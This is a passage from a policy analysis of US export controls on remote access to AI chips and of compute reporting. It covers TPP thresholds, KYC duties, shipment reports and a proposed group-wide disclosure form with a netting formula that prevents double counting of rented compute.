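To deal with this, the rule requires a seller who wants to show that it lacked knowledge to obtain information about the data centre's KYC checks and be able to give it to BIS. The checks must cover direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone located or headquartered in a restricted country. According to the rule's preamble, this is meant to stop companies from escaping through restructurings or spin-offs.

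These checks collect more information than the licence test uses. If a Chinese company owns 30% of a Singaporean developer, the data centre should record the stake, but the developer is a restricted customer only if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in a restricted country. Someone totalling compute for export-control purposes would want the stake on file, because it could turn out to give the Chinese company control.

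If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the seller must treat this as a red flag. Until the seller resolves it, the law presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use. This presumption is much stronger than the contract clauses that cloud providers use with resellers. A data centre that cites its customers' privacy or a local secrecy law may be unable to buy chips.

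These files are hard to compile into a total, though, because the sellers keep them and BIS sees them only when it asks. One data centre may buy from a chipmaker, two server makers and a distributor at different times, so four companies could hold different versions of its customer list, none of them current. The information is also second-hand, since the seller relies on what the data centre reports, and the data centre relies partly on what its customers report.

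### What 12 million TPP means in chips

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them total 11,984,824, just under the threshold, and 758 total 12,000,656, just over it. The longer National Law Review article calculates the same figure for other hardware.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
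| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s (GB200 NVL72) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s (GB300 NVL72) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Small differences in a chip's rating matter near the threshold. At 36,000 TPP, a B200 is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, compared with 2.5 in Epoch AI's figures. The 2.5 ratio would lower the threshold from 334 B200s to 304, so a seller and an official need to use the same specification sheet.

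The new threshold is low. It is equivalent to 758 H100s, which need about 1.1 megawatts of IT power at Epoch AI's estimate of 1,472 watts each. BIS's May 2025 guidance had told exporters to look carefully at data centres above 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 6,800 H100s, or nine times the new threshold. OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 was about 2,300 times the threshold.

The quoted threshold has no time element, which can produce odd results. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays under it, at 11.1 million TPP, and uses up to 6.1 million chip-hours. One that rents 800 for a week exceeds it with 134,400 chip-hours. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't define "remote access". Without a definition, it is hard to know whether a customer has "access" to chips it has reserved but never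 switched on.

### Three customers with 300 chips each

Suppose three unrelated Chinese customers each rent 300 H100s from a data centre in Thailand. Each has access to about 4.7 million TPP, well under the threshold, but together they have 14.2 million. The data centre exceeds the threshold only if the rule adds restricted customers together, and lawyers can't tell from the wording whether it does.

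The preamble uses the singular when it introduces the control, describing access provided "to or for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country. But it refers to compute provided to "companies" when it explains which existing data centres need a licence by February. The shorter of the two *National Law Review* articles likewise uses "a company", while the longer one uses "companies". Aggregate TPP is a sum over chips, and the word "aggregate" doesn't specify whose chips to include.

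The rule's purpose doesn't settle whether to add customers' chips together either. BIS wants to stop restricted companies from getting enough compute to train or run advanced models. Three companies with 900 chips between them can't train one model on all 900 unless they cooperate, so adding their chips together looks pointless. The rule would then also cover a data centre that rents one eight-GPU server to each of 100 small Chinese start-ups, because together they would have 800 H100s. But if BIS counts every customer separately, a developer could open accounts through several front companies and keep each one at 757 H100s.

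Three subsidiaries of the same Chinese group are an easier case. Each is a separate company, but the rule covers compute provided "to or for" a restricted company, and compute provided to the subsidiaries is arguably *for* their parent. Any other reading would make the rule trivial to evade.

Until BIS clears this up, a careful seller would add all restricted customers together. If that proves wrong, the seller has applied for a licence it didn't need, whereas wrongly counting them separately could result in an illegal export. BIS may need to consult others before it answers, because its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

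### An older rule about half a data centre

Separately, section 744.23(a)(3), which dates from 2023, restricts exports of advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or another restricted place. BIS now reads this to cover chips in a third country if a restricted company uses more than half of the data centre's compute, whatever the data centre's size.

| Data centre outside the US | Restricted customers | New control: more than 12 million TPP | Older control: more than half |
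|---|---|---|---|
| 400 H100s | One, with 250 (4.0 million TPP, 63%) | No | Yes |
| 1,200 H100s | One, with 800 (12.7 million TPP, 67%) | Yes | Yes |
| 2,000 H100s | Three, with 300 each (14.2 million TPP together, 45%) | Unclear | No |
| 100,000 H100s | One, with 5,000 (79.2 million TPP, 5%) | Yes | No |

Calculating a customer's share under the older control requires knowing the data centre's total compute as well as the customer's part of it. An operator could bring that share below half by adding chips to the site or drawing its boundary more widely.

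The controversial part is the date from which BIS says a licence was required. If BIS is right, a data centre that has worked mainly for one Chinese company since 2023 has needed a licence all along. The longer National Law Review article is sarcastic about this claim. Many in the industry had good reason to think otherwise, because BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export regulations. WilmerHale adds that BIS supported the proposed Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a new law to control such services. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) likewise describes the earlier controls as restricting shipments while Chinese companies could rent capacity elsewhere.

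BIS's position looks weak for the years before the rule and somewhat stronger for chips shipped since, because the new text at least states what BIS requires of sellers. A court could still find that BIS has exceeded the powers Congress gave it, and the customer records that the rule depends on might then no longer be compulsory.

### A monthly report of shipments

The rule's monthly report comes from a different provision. Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, now requires a licence. BIS waives this requirement if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter, or whoever else moves the chips, files the report set out in section 743.10.

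The report is due on the first business day of the month after delivery. For a delivery in December 2026, that is Monday, 4 January 2027. A completed report might look like this.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Parties to the transaction | A Californian server maker and the Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company |
| Their ultimate parents | The server maker itself and the American cloud company |
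| Ultimate destination and any additional end users | A data centre in Johor, no others |
| Export classification, down to the paragraph | 4A090.a |
| Product name and stock number (SKU) | An eight-GPU B200 server |
| TPP | 36,000 per GPU |
| Quantity | 200 servers |
| Transaction date | 10 December 2026 |

An official reading this should first check whether the TPP figure is for a chip (36,000), a server (288,000) or the whole delivery (57.6 million), because confusing them would make a total wrong by a factor of up to 1,600. BIS posts filing instructions for the rule's exemptions on its website and warns that they may change, so reports from different months may not be directly comparable.

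The ultimate-parent field improves on Nvidia's practice of classifying RiCloud AI by its San Jose office. But the report records only a shipment, and adding up shipments doesn't show how many chips a company holds. The example below follows the same 1,600 chips after they arrive.

| Event | New monthly report? | Chips in all reports so far | Chips the group has in the five countries |
|---|---|---|---|
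| December: 1,600 arrive in Malaysia | Yes | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| March: 400 move to Singapore | Yes | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| June: 600 go to Japan | No | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| August: 100 break and go for scrap | No | 2,000 | 900 |

By August, a reader would infer from the reports more than twice the true number of chips. They would also leave out every chip that arrived before the rule took effect. And the cloud company can rent all 900 chips to someone else without changing the reports, since a customer who rents server time doesn't obviously count as an end user of the shipped product.

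Serial numbers would fix the double count for Singapore, because an official could see that the 400 chips were among the original 1,600. They aren't among the fields in National Law Review's list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already requires serial numbers for certain exported supercomputers and thermal-imaging cameras under *Part 743*, its special reporting rules.

Part 743 also requires a quarterly report from chip factories. It gives the quantity of advanced chips that a factory sold to each designer in a certain class, with the product names and a customer-vetting form. This report also records sales, but at an earlier stage, before anyone has put the chips into servers. BIS's January rule on exports to China requires sellers to total their shipments. Under the version in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of the amount shipped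 to customers for use in the United States. A seller can calculate this ratio from its shipments without knowing how many of the chips still work.

The monthly report also covers only one group of recipients. Chips for a Malaysian company in Malaysia need a licence, so BIS has a record of them in its licensing files. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the United Arab Emirates also has a licence requirement, with its own exception for transactions between approved companies. An official who wanted to account for all the chips going to South-East Asia and the Gulf would have to combine the licences, the monthly reports and whatever each exception requires.

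Malaysia's trade minister has announced that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This may soon give Malaysia better data on the chips in its territory, because power readings would at least show whether chips that arrived are still running, which American shipment reports can't show.

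### The exemption for recommender systems

The new data-centre control doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as software that picks videos for social media users or products for online shoppers. BIS exempted these systems on the grounds that they don't pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance and Alibaba run them on a huge scale, so the exemption could cover a large number of chips.

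Relying on it requires a filing with BIS. The customer must also use the compute only for a qualifying system, so a cluster that ranks videos during the day and trains a language model at night doesn't qualify.

A filing can establish what the customer intends, but the same GPUs can do both jobs. To judge the claim, an official would need the data centre's usage records for the whole period. Cloud providers can probably tell training from serving, as Heim and colleagues argue. But recommender companies also train their models, and without looking at the code, it may be hard to distinguish that from training a language model. So the chips should appear in an export-control total with a note that they are exempt. Leaving them out would repeat the mistake of exempting "safety chips".

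### Compute inside the United States

A Chinese company that rents 100,000 H100s in Virginia is outside the rule. Section 744.24 restricts both exports and transfers within foreign countries, and nobody has exported a chip that stays in an American data centre. The rule therefore doesn't require any seller to collect the data centre's customer checks, and the chips appear in no monthly report.

The gap is large because most of the compute in question is in the United States. American companies own most of the world's AI chips and keep many of them there, and the Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese companies probably rent some of these. The customer-identification rule proposed in 2024 would have covered these rentals if it had become final. American agencies can demand records from a data centre in Virginia more easily than from one in Johor, but they would still have to know which data centre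 to ask.

### One developer in four other records

Several other laws produce numbers that look useful for calculating a total. Suppose Z's 20,000 rented H100s are all in one Irish data centre. Z trains a model on them for 60 days and offers it to customers in Europe and California.

| Record | What it would show about Z |
|---|---|
| Training documentation under the EU AI Act | About 8.2 × 10²⁵ operations for one model |
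| EU data-centre energy database | About 29 megawatts of IT power, under the names of the data centre's owner and operator |
| California's frontier AI law | Nothing, because the model is below the threshold |
| The cloud provider's annual report to investors | "Customer B, 12% of revenue", or nothing if Z pays less than 10% |

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document the compute used to train each one, and to give this information to the EU's AI Office on request. If training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, the company also has to notify the European Commission. The Commission's 2025 guidelines let companies estimate compute much as in Avellar and Grunewald's audit, with an error of up to 30%, so Z could honestly report anything from about 6.3 to 11.7 × 10²⁵.

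Even an exact figure would reveal little about Z's holdings, because Z could have done the same training on 80,000 chips in 15 days, and because the figure leaves out the chips that serve customers. But it is the only one of the four records that measures what a developer did with its compute, so it is useful for detecting very large training runs.

The energy database covers data centres in the EU with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, enough for about 340 H100s. Operators report data such as power capacity, energy use and water use every year. The threshold is lower than BIS's and applies whoever the customers are, so coverage should be good. But the database records sites, so it doesn't list a tenant like Z, and it doesn't count AI chips. An analyst who knew only that the site had 29 megawatts might guess that it was full of B200s and estimate its capacity at 35,000 H100e.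 The public can't make even this estimate for a single site, because the Commission publishes only national and EU totals.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect in January 2027. Z would have had to train for another 13 days to reach that threshold. Developers above it have duties such as publishing safety frameworks and reporting serious incidents, and the largest by revenue have additional duties. None of them has to state how many chips it owns or rents, so outsiders learn only one thing about a developer's compute, which is that the developer has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

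Securities filings are public and come from audited companies, but they report money rather than compute. Under American accounting rules, a company must disclose when a customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, and how much, but it need not name the customer. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia reported three such direct customers, A, B and C, at 12%, 11% and 11% of revenue of about $130 billion. Customer A therefore spent nearly $16 billion. Nvidia's direct customers include server makers, so Customer A may have been one that bought chips for many cloud companies. A customer that spent $12 billion would have been below the 10% threshold, so Nvidia would not have had to disclose it.

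Some companies disclose more, as CoreWeave did when it named Microsoft as the source of 62% of its 2024 revenue. That figure is useful for tracing Microsoft's rented compute, but converting the revenue into a number of chips requires assuming a price. The accounting rules also partly resolve the question about the three customers in Thailand, because they treat companies under common control as one customer and unrelated companies as separate ones. BIS could adopt the same test by adding one sentence to its rules.

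### Earlier American attempts at a total

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI came closer to a register of compute inside the United States. It required companies to report any very large computing cluster they acquired or possessed, with its location and total computing power. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations a second in one data centre, which is about 50,500 H100s at their 8-bit peak or twice as many at their 16-bit peak. The order didn't specify a number format. The threshold also applied to each cluster separately, so a company with 200,000 H100s split evenly among five clusters would have had nothing to report.

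In September 2024, BIS proposed turning this into quarterly reports on clusters and on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, including those planned for the next six months. It expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. BIS never finalised the rule, and Trump later revoked the order.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited where companies could put their compute. Most buyers in most countries would have faced caps, though anyone could have bought up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The largest cloud companies could have qualified for a general authorisation if they kept no more than 25% of their "total AI computing power" outside the United States and a group of close allies. The November 2026 rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

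That 25% cap is the closest American regulations have come to defining a corporate group's total. The total, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the text, is the combined TPP of all advanced chips owned by the company and its subsidiaries and parents. To comply, a cloud company would have had to keep an up-to-date count across the whole group, including retired and relocated chips. But the definition covers only chips the group owns, so a developer that rented all its chips would have had a total of zero.

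## Designing a disclosure form that can be checked

Besides who owns the chips, someone checking a total needs to know which companies belong to the group, where the chips are, who runs them, and who supplies capacity to whom. A form can cover this in four tables, linked by identifiers. Software, not the filer, calculates the total by adding up the rows under whichever reporting boundary the reader needs, so nobody can hide a choice of boundary in a single total.

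The example records below come from an invented case. Developer Z rents 8,000 B200s in Texas from a cloud provider, P, which leases 10,000 B200s from a financing vehicle, V.

### Entities

| Field | Example record | Error or concealment exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | E-2, Z Labs Ltd, with its Legal Entity Identifier | One company filing under two names |
| Direct parent | E-1, Z Inc. | A subsidiary missing from the group's total |
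| Basis of control | Majority of votes | A company that the group controls without owning most of it |
| Evidence and date | Company register extract, 1 October 2026 | Ownership that has since changed |

The form gives five options for the basis of control: majority of votes, right to appoint the board, contract, trust, or unresolved. A trust needs separate rows for the party that holds title, the party that exercises control and the party that receives the benefit. V gets a row even though it has no parent in Z's group or P's, because otherwise its chips would have no owner in the database.

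Only companies that own, run, rent or supply chips, and the parents above them, need rows on the form. This limits the work for large groups, which will object that they have hundreds of subsidiaries.

### Sites

| Field | Example record | Error or concealment exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Location | S-1, map coordinates in Texas | Two companies counting one building under different names |
| Operator | E-3 (P) | A building that the owner and tenant each leave to the other |
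| IT power | 24 MW | More chips than the building can run |
| Linked sites | S-2 | One cluster presented as several small ones |

Operators have good reasons not to publish a site's coordinates, which could help an attacker, or its IT power, which shows competitors how much room P has to grow. At Epoch AI's estimate of 2,080 watts per B200, 10,000 B200s need 20.8 megawatts. That leaves 3.2 of the site's 24 megawatts, enough for about 1,500 more. A regulator needs both fields, but a public version of the form could give just the country.

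### Holdings

| Field | Example record | Error or concealment exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Site | H-1, at S-1 | Chips that nobody can go and look at |
| Chip model | B200 | A unit chosen to make the total look larger or smaller |
| Quantity, in chips | 10,000 | Servers reported as chips |
| Title holder | E-4 (V) | Two companies claiming the same chips, or neither doing so |
| Status | Installed | Stored or retired chips in a working total |
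| Date | 30 September 2026 | Chips counted both before and after a move |

Software can catch some mistakes by comparing this table with the sites. If someone converting servers to chips multiplied by eight twice and entered 80,000 chips, they would need 166 megawatts, and the software could reject the row immediately. If someone entered the 1,250 servers as chips, the implied power would be only 2.6 megawatts. That is suspiciously low, but a half-empty building could also explain it, so a person has to ask which it is.

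A file of serial numbers should accompany each row, so that software can detect when the same chip appears in two places. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to keep a central registry of serial numbers and owners, partly to allow such cross-checks. A well-run data centre needs an inventory anyway, so producing the file shouldn't be a great burden. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS already requires one class of approved foreign data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

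### Supply links

| Field | Example record | Error or concealment exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | L-2, from E-3 (P) | A developer leaving out one of its clouds |
| Recipient | E-2 (Z Labs) | A cloud leaving out one of its customers |
| Model and quantity | B200, 8,000 | Each side claiming a different amount |
| Start and end | 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2028 | A rental that falls between two reporting dates |
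| Right to resell | No | A reseller counted as the end user |

Another row, L-1, records V's lease of all 10,000 chips to P. Together the tables show that V owns 10,000 B200s, P runs all 10,000, and Z can use 8,000 of them (20,000 H100e). The link between P and Z Labs lists a chip model and quantity rather than particular chips, because P may pool its hardware. P and Z Labs each file the link, so a regulator can check whether their versions match.

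Cloud providers will object most strongly to naming recipients, because that would disclose their customer lists. Leaving prices off the form would help a little, and prices aren't needed to calculate total compute. Cryptographic methods might also protect some of the names.

Every row in the four tables also needs the name of the person responsible for it. The manager in Texas can vouch for the number of chips in the building but probably not for who controls V. If one executive signs the whole form, that executive can blame another department for a wrong row.

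### A partial design that already exists

Avellar and Grunewald have designed a machine-readable record for the checks that chip exporters make on their customers. Like the first two tables, it covers the customer's identity, beneficial owners, corporate control and affiliations, and the sites where the customer will use the chips. It also records the intended use, the results of screening against government blacklists, any red flags and how the exporter resolved them, and an overall risk rating. Each submission includes a customer number, facility addresses, licence numbers and the threshold that applies.

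The best part of the design is an automatic completeness check. Software would compare the submissions with export licences, shipping records, invoices and serial counts, then flag duplicates, reports for the wrong facility and customers with no report. The check matters because exporters themselves have to identify which customers cross the threshold, so an exporter that wanted to avoid scrutiny could fail to report them.

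The check works for sales because goods that cross a border leave a shipping record. Renting out a chip that is already in a data centre creates no such record, so the design would need something like the supply-links table to cover cloud customers. The risk rating is also hard to check, since two exporters could honestly rate the same customer differently.

### Why the threshold has to cover the whole group

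Suppose the law requires a report from every company with more than 10,000 H100e. One developer has 45,000. Its three subsidiaries own 9,000 each, and it rents 9,000 from each of two outside vehicles.

| Threshold of 10,000 H100e applied to | Who files | H100e reported |
|---|---|---|
| Each legal entity | Nobody | 0 |
| The group, counting chips it owns | The developer | 27,000 |
| The group, counting chips it owns or rents | The developer | 45,000 |

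If the reporting threshold applies to each entity separately, a company can avoid it by splitting its chips among subsidiaries, since a new subsidiary costs almost nothing compared with 9,000 chips. A group-wide threshold removes this incentive because moving chips between subsidiaries doesn't change the group's total. But the total has to include rented chips, or a group could reduce it by selling chips and leasing them back.

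A threshold of 10,000 H100e would keep the number of filers manageable. About 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, so at most 2,000 groups could each have owned that much, and the true number was surely far smaller because five American companies owned most of the chips. The threshold will need to change as chips improve. For checks on what customers do with compute, Avellar and Grunewald suggest reviewing thresholds periodically or tying them to a measure such as annual compute production.

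A minimum size for supply links could bring back the splitting problem, because a customer might open ten small accounts to stay below it. Providers could instead combine small customers in one row, such as "410 other accounts, 1,300 chips". The rows would still add up to everything the provider supplies, and an unusually large combined row would prompt questions.

### How one tax form counted the same profit twice

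Tax authorities already use a common form for multinational groups. Under a standard from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, groups with annual revenue above €750 million file a country-by-country report. It has a row for each country and columns for revenue, profit, tax, employees and other figures. The report covers a group's subsidiaries regardless of their size.

Companies used the same template for country-by-country reports but counted different things as profit. According to the OECD's *Important disclaimer regarding the limitations of the Country-by-Country report statistics* (2023), the instructions excluded dividends from companies' own subsidiaries from revenue but didn't mention them under profit. Suppose a subsidiary earns €100 million and pays €80 million of it to its parent as a dividend. If the parent counts the dividend as profit, it will report €180 million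 for the group.

Several tax authorities tried to measure the effect on the profit that groups reported in their home country.

| Home country | Reported profit | Dividends included |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2017 | About £110 billion | About £55 billion |
| Netherlands, yearly average for 2016–2022 | €34.0 billion | About €7.0 billion |
| Sweden, 2017 | SEK 512 billion | Up to SEK 266 billion |

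All three are estimates. The OECD's note on Sweden assumes that every company included its dividends. The OECD's note on the Netherlands reports that the Dutch authorities found another €6.8 billion of overstatement, probably from items such as capital gains and differences in accounting standards. The two overstatements together made reported profit almost 70% too high. In Italy, removing the dividends lowered the median profit for 2016 from €53.4 million to €31.8 million, according to the OECD.

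Only about a quarter of British groups had included dividends, but this doubled the national figure. HMRC, the British tax authority, concluded that it couldn't ask them to amend their reports, because they hadn't broken any instruction. The OECD's *Note on Country-Specific Analysis* for the United Kingdom describes how HMRC used software to search companies' tax calculations for phrases that suggested dividends, then extracted the amounts by hand.

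The OECD corrected the instructions in 2019, for financial years starting in 2020 or later. In May 2024 it had to exclude group contributions, another kind of payment within groups (RegFollower). The OECD's *Country-by-country reporting statistics* (2026), which cover more than 9,400 groups, still warn that profits for 2023 may include internal dividends.

*Benchmarking Country-by-Country Reports* (Aliprandi and von Zedlitz, 2023) compared 94 reports that 67 corporate groups had published voluntarily with the same groups' consolidated accounts, which remove internal transactions. Revenue, tax paid and employee numbers matched almost exactly. Profit usually matched too, but in a few groups internal dividends had inflated it by two to ten times. An average doesn't show that variation, and the paper cites one such average, an estimate that 14% of total US profit was double counted. Capital and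 accumulated earnings matched worst, because a group often invests the same money through a chain of subsidiaries and each one reports it.

Each chip has one title holder, much as an employee is usually on one payroll, so the holdings table should be fairly safe from double counting. Rented capacity is easier to double count because, like capital, it passes down a chain of companies. If the form had a single column called "AI compute", V, P and Z could report a total of 28,000 chips when only 10,000 exist. Keeping holdings and supply links in separate tables prevents this, but the instructions still have to define every field. It would be wise to have several companies fill in the form for the same invented case before the law takes effect.

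Readers can also double count data that filers reported correctly. Blouin and Robinson (2020), in *Double counting accounting*, argue that researchers overstated the profits in tax havens because they misunderstood how a different set of American statistics treats indirectly owned companies. A compute database should therefore include totals for each boundary, so that users don't have to work out which rows to add.

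### What tagged accounts gained and lost

Since 2009, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required companies to label the figures in their accounts with standard codes in a format called XBRL. A computer can then find the revenue of every listed company without anyone reading the accounts. The SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2026) cites studies finding that machine-readable accounts made information easier to process and share prices more informative, though it also cites some with contrary findings. *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice* found that companies also began disclosing more.

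Companies may create their own tag only if the standard list has no suitable one, but they do so often, and software can't automatically compare the figures under these tags with other companies' figures. The SEC's *U.S. GAAP* (2024) reports that company-specific tags made up 17–18% of the total from 2017 to 2019 and 19–21% in 2020, depending on the type of company. The rate has since fallen for most types. Among companies using international accounting standards, the rate in 2019 was 19% for the main statements but 42% with the footnotes included (XBRL US, 2020).

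Some company-specific tags are useful, however. *Extended XBRL Tags and Financial Analysts' Forecast Error and Dispersion* found that analysts' forecasts were more accurate when footnotes contained more of these tags, but the relationship was slightly negative for tags in the main statements. Presumably the footnote tags describe something unusual about the company, while many of the others just rename an ordinary item.

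Tagging errors were a serious problem in the early years. One study quoted in Cooley's *XBRL* could not find any users who were "comfortable with the reliability" of the data. According to CFO, the study suggested closer oversight or making companies resolve their errors. The SEC still publishes staff notices about tagging errors. These complaints and notices don't show how common the errors are now.

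A compute form should use coded values for almost everything, with an "other" option that requires an explanation. The regulator could review those explanations each quarter and either add a new code or move the entry to an existing one. Free text alone would be much less useful. Companies could explain their treatment of dividends in notes to their country-by-country reports, but the OECD found the notes hard to analyse because they followed no standard format.

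The benefits of tagging go to people who use the data, while the costs fall mostly on companies and the SEC (XBRL US, 2026). AI companies could fairly make the same complaint about a compute form. The best answer is to let them file once for several authorities. Nine American financial agencies have proposed common identifiers for companies, places and dates, which would make single filing easier if compute regulators adopted them too.

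### Confidential or public, quarterly or after a change

The full form should be confidential, with a shorter public version that leaves out customer names and exact locations. Those details are commercially sensitive, and publishing them would make companies oppose the whole scheme. Publishing the rest may make companies more careful, because ordinary readers can easily misread an inflated figure. *The Long Way to Tax Transparency* (2022) suggests this about tax reports. Publication also lets outsiders find errors, as they did in the British ownership register.

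Even a national total can reveal how many chips a company has. If a country has two large cloud providers and publishes a total of 50,000 chips, the one with 30,000 can work out that the other has 20,000. Tax authorities have the same problem. Of 109 jurisdictions that required country-by-country reports for 2023, only 60 supplied statistics to the OECD, and many of the others had too few reports to publish anything without exposing individual companies. A public compute report could show how many chips each large corporate group owns and rents by region, after a delay of perhaps six months.

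American securities law requires listed companies to file full reports on fixed dates and also to announce certain events within four business days. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, warn that fixed dates alone can delay important information and encourage companies to time their actions around the reporting dates.

Annual reports would be far too infrequent for compute. At the rate OpenAI's estimated fleet grew in 2025, a three-month-old figure would be only 69% of the current one. A reasonable compromise would be a quarterly report plus early notice of any change above, say, 10% of the group's total. Routine repairs wouldn't trigger the notice. Avellar and Grunewald cite an American supercomputing centre that replaced about 0.45% of its GPUs a year. Notices alone wouldn't be enough, because a regulator that received none couldn't tell whether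 nothing had changed or the company had stopped filing.

### Corrections that leave the old figure visible

Suppose P finds in November that 600 of the 10,000 chips in row H-1 were still in crates on 30 September. It should file version 2, which lists 9,400 as installed and 600 as stored, with the date and a reason code. Version 1 stays in the database, so a regulator can see whether P tends to correct its figures soon after filing or only when an inspection is due.

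The reason codes should distinguish errors from late information and rule changes. The law should also specify when a rule change requires companies to restate old figures, which would have saved HMRC from having to search through tax calculations. Regulators need to keep their own adjustments separate from the figures companies report. According to the OECD, some countries accepted companies' tax figures as reported while others revised them, sometimes without consulting the company, which made national statistics harder to compare.

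### False rows and missing filers

None of this prevents a consistent lie. If P and Z agree to report a rental of 3,000 chips instead of 8,000, and P lists the other 5,000 as spare, every table will still add up. Serial numbers don't solve the problem either. In a 2026 indictment that Avellar and Grunewald describe, US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro helped smuggle servers to China and staged dummy ones, with copied labels and serial-number stickers, for inspectors to find. A form describing those dummies could have been complete and consistent. In such a case, the form is useful mainly because a named person has signed a specific false statement.

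Companies that never file are even harder to detect. Securities law leaves out many of them, and Strauss and colleagues note that large AI companies have been able to stay private partly by raising money through special purpose vehicles. A compute law should therefore apply to anyone with enough chips, publicly traded or not. The software can flag a company that hasn't filed if P names it as a customer, but not if P also leaves it out.

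## Adding the reports up without gaps or double counting

Rented compute passes down a chain of companies, so adding up their reports would count it several times. *AI Server Demand Is Becoming Three Markets* (Bajarin, 2026) describes one cluster that appears in the figures of its manufacturer, two cloud companies and an AI developer. Bajarin avoids the double count by listing each server only under its owner.

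Counting chips by owner works for a world total, but it doesn't show who can use them. Subtracting what each company rents out gives figures that show this and still add up to the right total.

### The netting formula

For each company:

Compute available for its own use = compute owned + compute rented in − compute rented out

If A, O, I and R stand for these four amounts in order, adding up every company's figures gives ΣA = ΣO + ΣI − ΣR. Every rental has one supplier and one recipient, so the same amount appears once in ΣI and once in ΣR. These two sums cancel out, leaving ΣA = ΣO, which means the total compute available to all companies equals the total they own.

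The number of layers doesn't change the total. If a reseller sits between the provider and the customer in a 5,000 H100e rental, it adds 5,000 to what companies rent in and 5,000 to what they rent out, and the two cancel. The formula also works for a loop, such as a cloud that rents chips to a competitor and then rents some of them back.

Rentals inside a corporate group cancel out because they add to one subsidiary's figure and subtract from another's. The group's total is the capacity it owns, plus what it rents from outsiders, minus what it rents to outsiders. The total for a country's companies is calculated the same way, treating all companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there as one group. This total includes the capacity they rent abroad.

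The proof depends on everyone reporting, using the same unit, and reporting for the same date. A difference in units can look like a miscount. Suppose a cloud rents 2,400 B200s to a developer. The cloud converts them at Epoch AI's ratio of 2.5 and reports 6,000 H100e, while the developer uses TPP and reports about 5,460. Both counted the chips correctly, but their reports differ by about 540 H100e. Collecting chip counts by model avoids this.

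### One chain, five companies

An SPV owns 10,000 H100e and leases all of it to a specialised cloud. The specialised cloud rents 8,000 to a larger cloud and 2,000 to a small company. The larger cloud keeps 2,000 for itself and rents 6,000 to an AI developer.

| Company | Owned | Rented in | Rented out | Available for own use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPV | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Specialised cloud | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
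| Larger cloud | 0 | 8,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Small company | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| AI developer | 0 | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 26,000 | 26,000 | 10,000 |

The formula gives the correct total of 10,000 H100e. Adding what the SPV, the two clouds and the developer each hold or rent gives 10,000 + 10,000 + 8,000 + 6,000 = 34,000 H100e, more than three times what exists. Including the small company raises that sum to 36,000.

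The specialised cloud's figure is zero even though it runs every chip and could cut off everyone below it. A competition authority would therefore still need the separate columns.

### What happens when a report is wrong

Each of the faults below starts again from the correct chain.

**The supplier and recipient disagree by 500.** The larger cloud reports renting 6,000 to the developer, but the developer reports only 5,500. The available compute adds up to 9,500, which is 500 less than the compute owned. The gap shows that someone made a mistake, but not who. If the small company also reports 2,500 instead of 2,000, the total returns to 10,000 and hides both mistakes. Software should therefore compare the supplier's and recipient's figures for every rental, as well as checking the total.

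**A contract starts on the last day of the quarter.** The larger cloud gives the developer access on 30 September and reports the rental. The developer leaves it out because billing starts on 1 October. Neither company counts the 6,000 H100e, so the total falls to 4,000. If the cloud leaves the rental out and the developer includes it, both count the 6,000 H100e and the total rises to 16,000.

Start dates on the form would reveal the cause. Reporting chip-hours as well would make the error much smaller, since one day of this rental is only about 1% of a full quarter's hours. But if both companies wrongly date the rental from 1 October, their reports will match, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

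**The larger cloud sells capacity twice.** A cloud can sell more chips than it has, just as airlines sell more seats than a plane has because some passengers don't turn up. Suppose the larger cloud promises another 3,000 H100e to a new customer. It now rents in 8,000 and rents out 9,000, so its own figure is −1,000. The total is still 10,000, because the negative figure offsets the 1,000 H100e that were sold but don't exist. Software that changed negative figures to zero would give a total of 11,000.

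Overselling on a smaller scale does not show in the reported figures. If the cloud promises the new customer only 1,500 of the 2,000 it is using itself, the cloud's figure is 500, which looks normal. Reports should separate guaranteed capacity from capacity that the cloud can take back when it is busy, and attribute the latter to the cloud.

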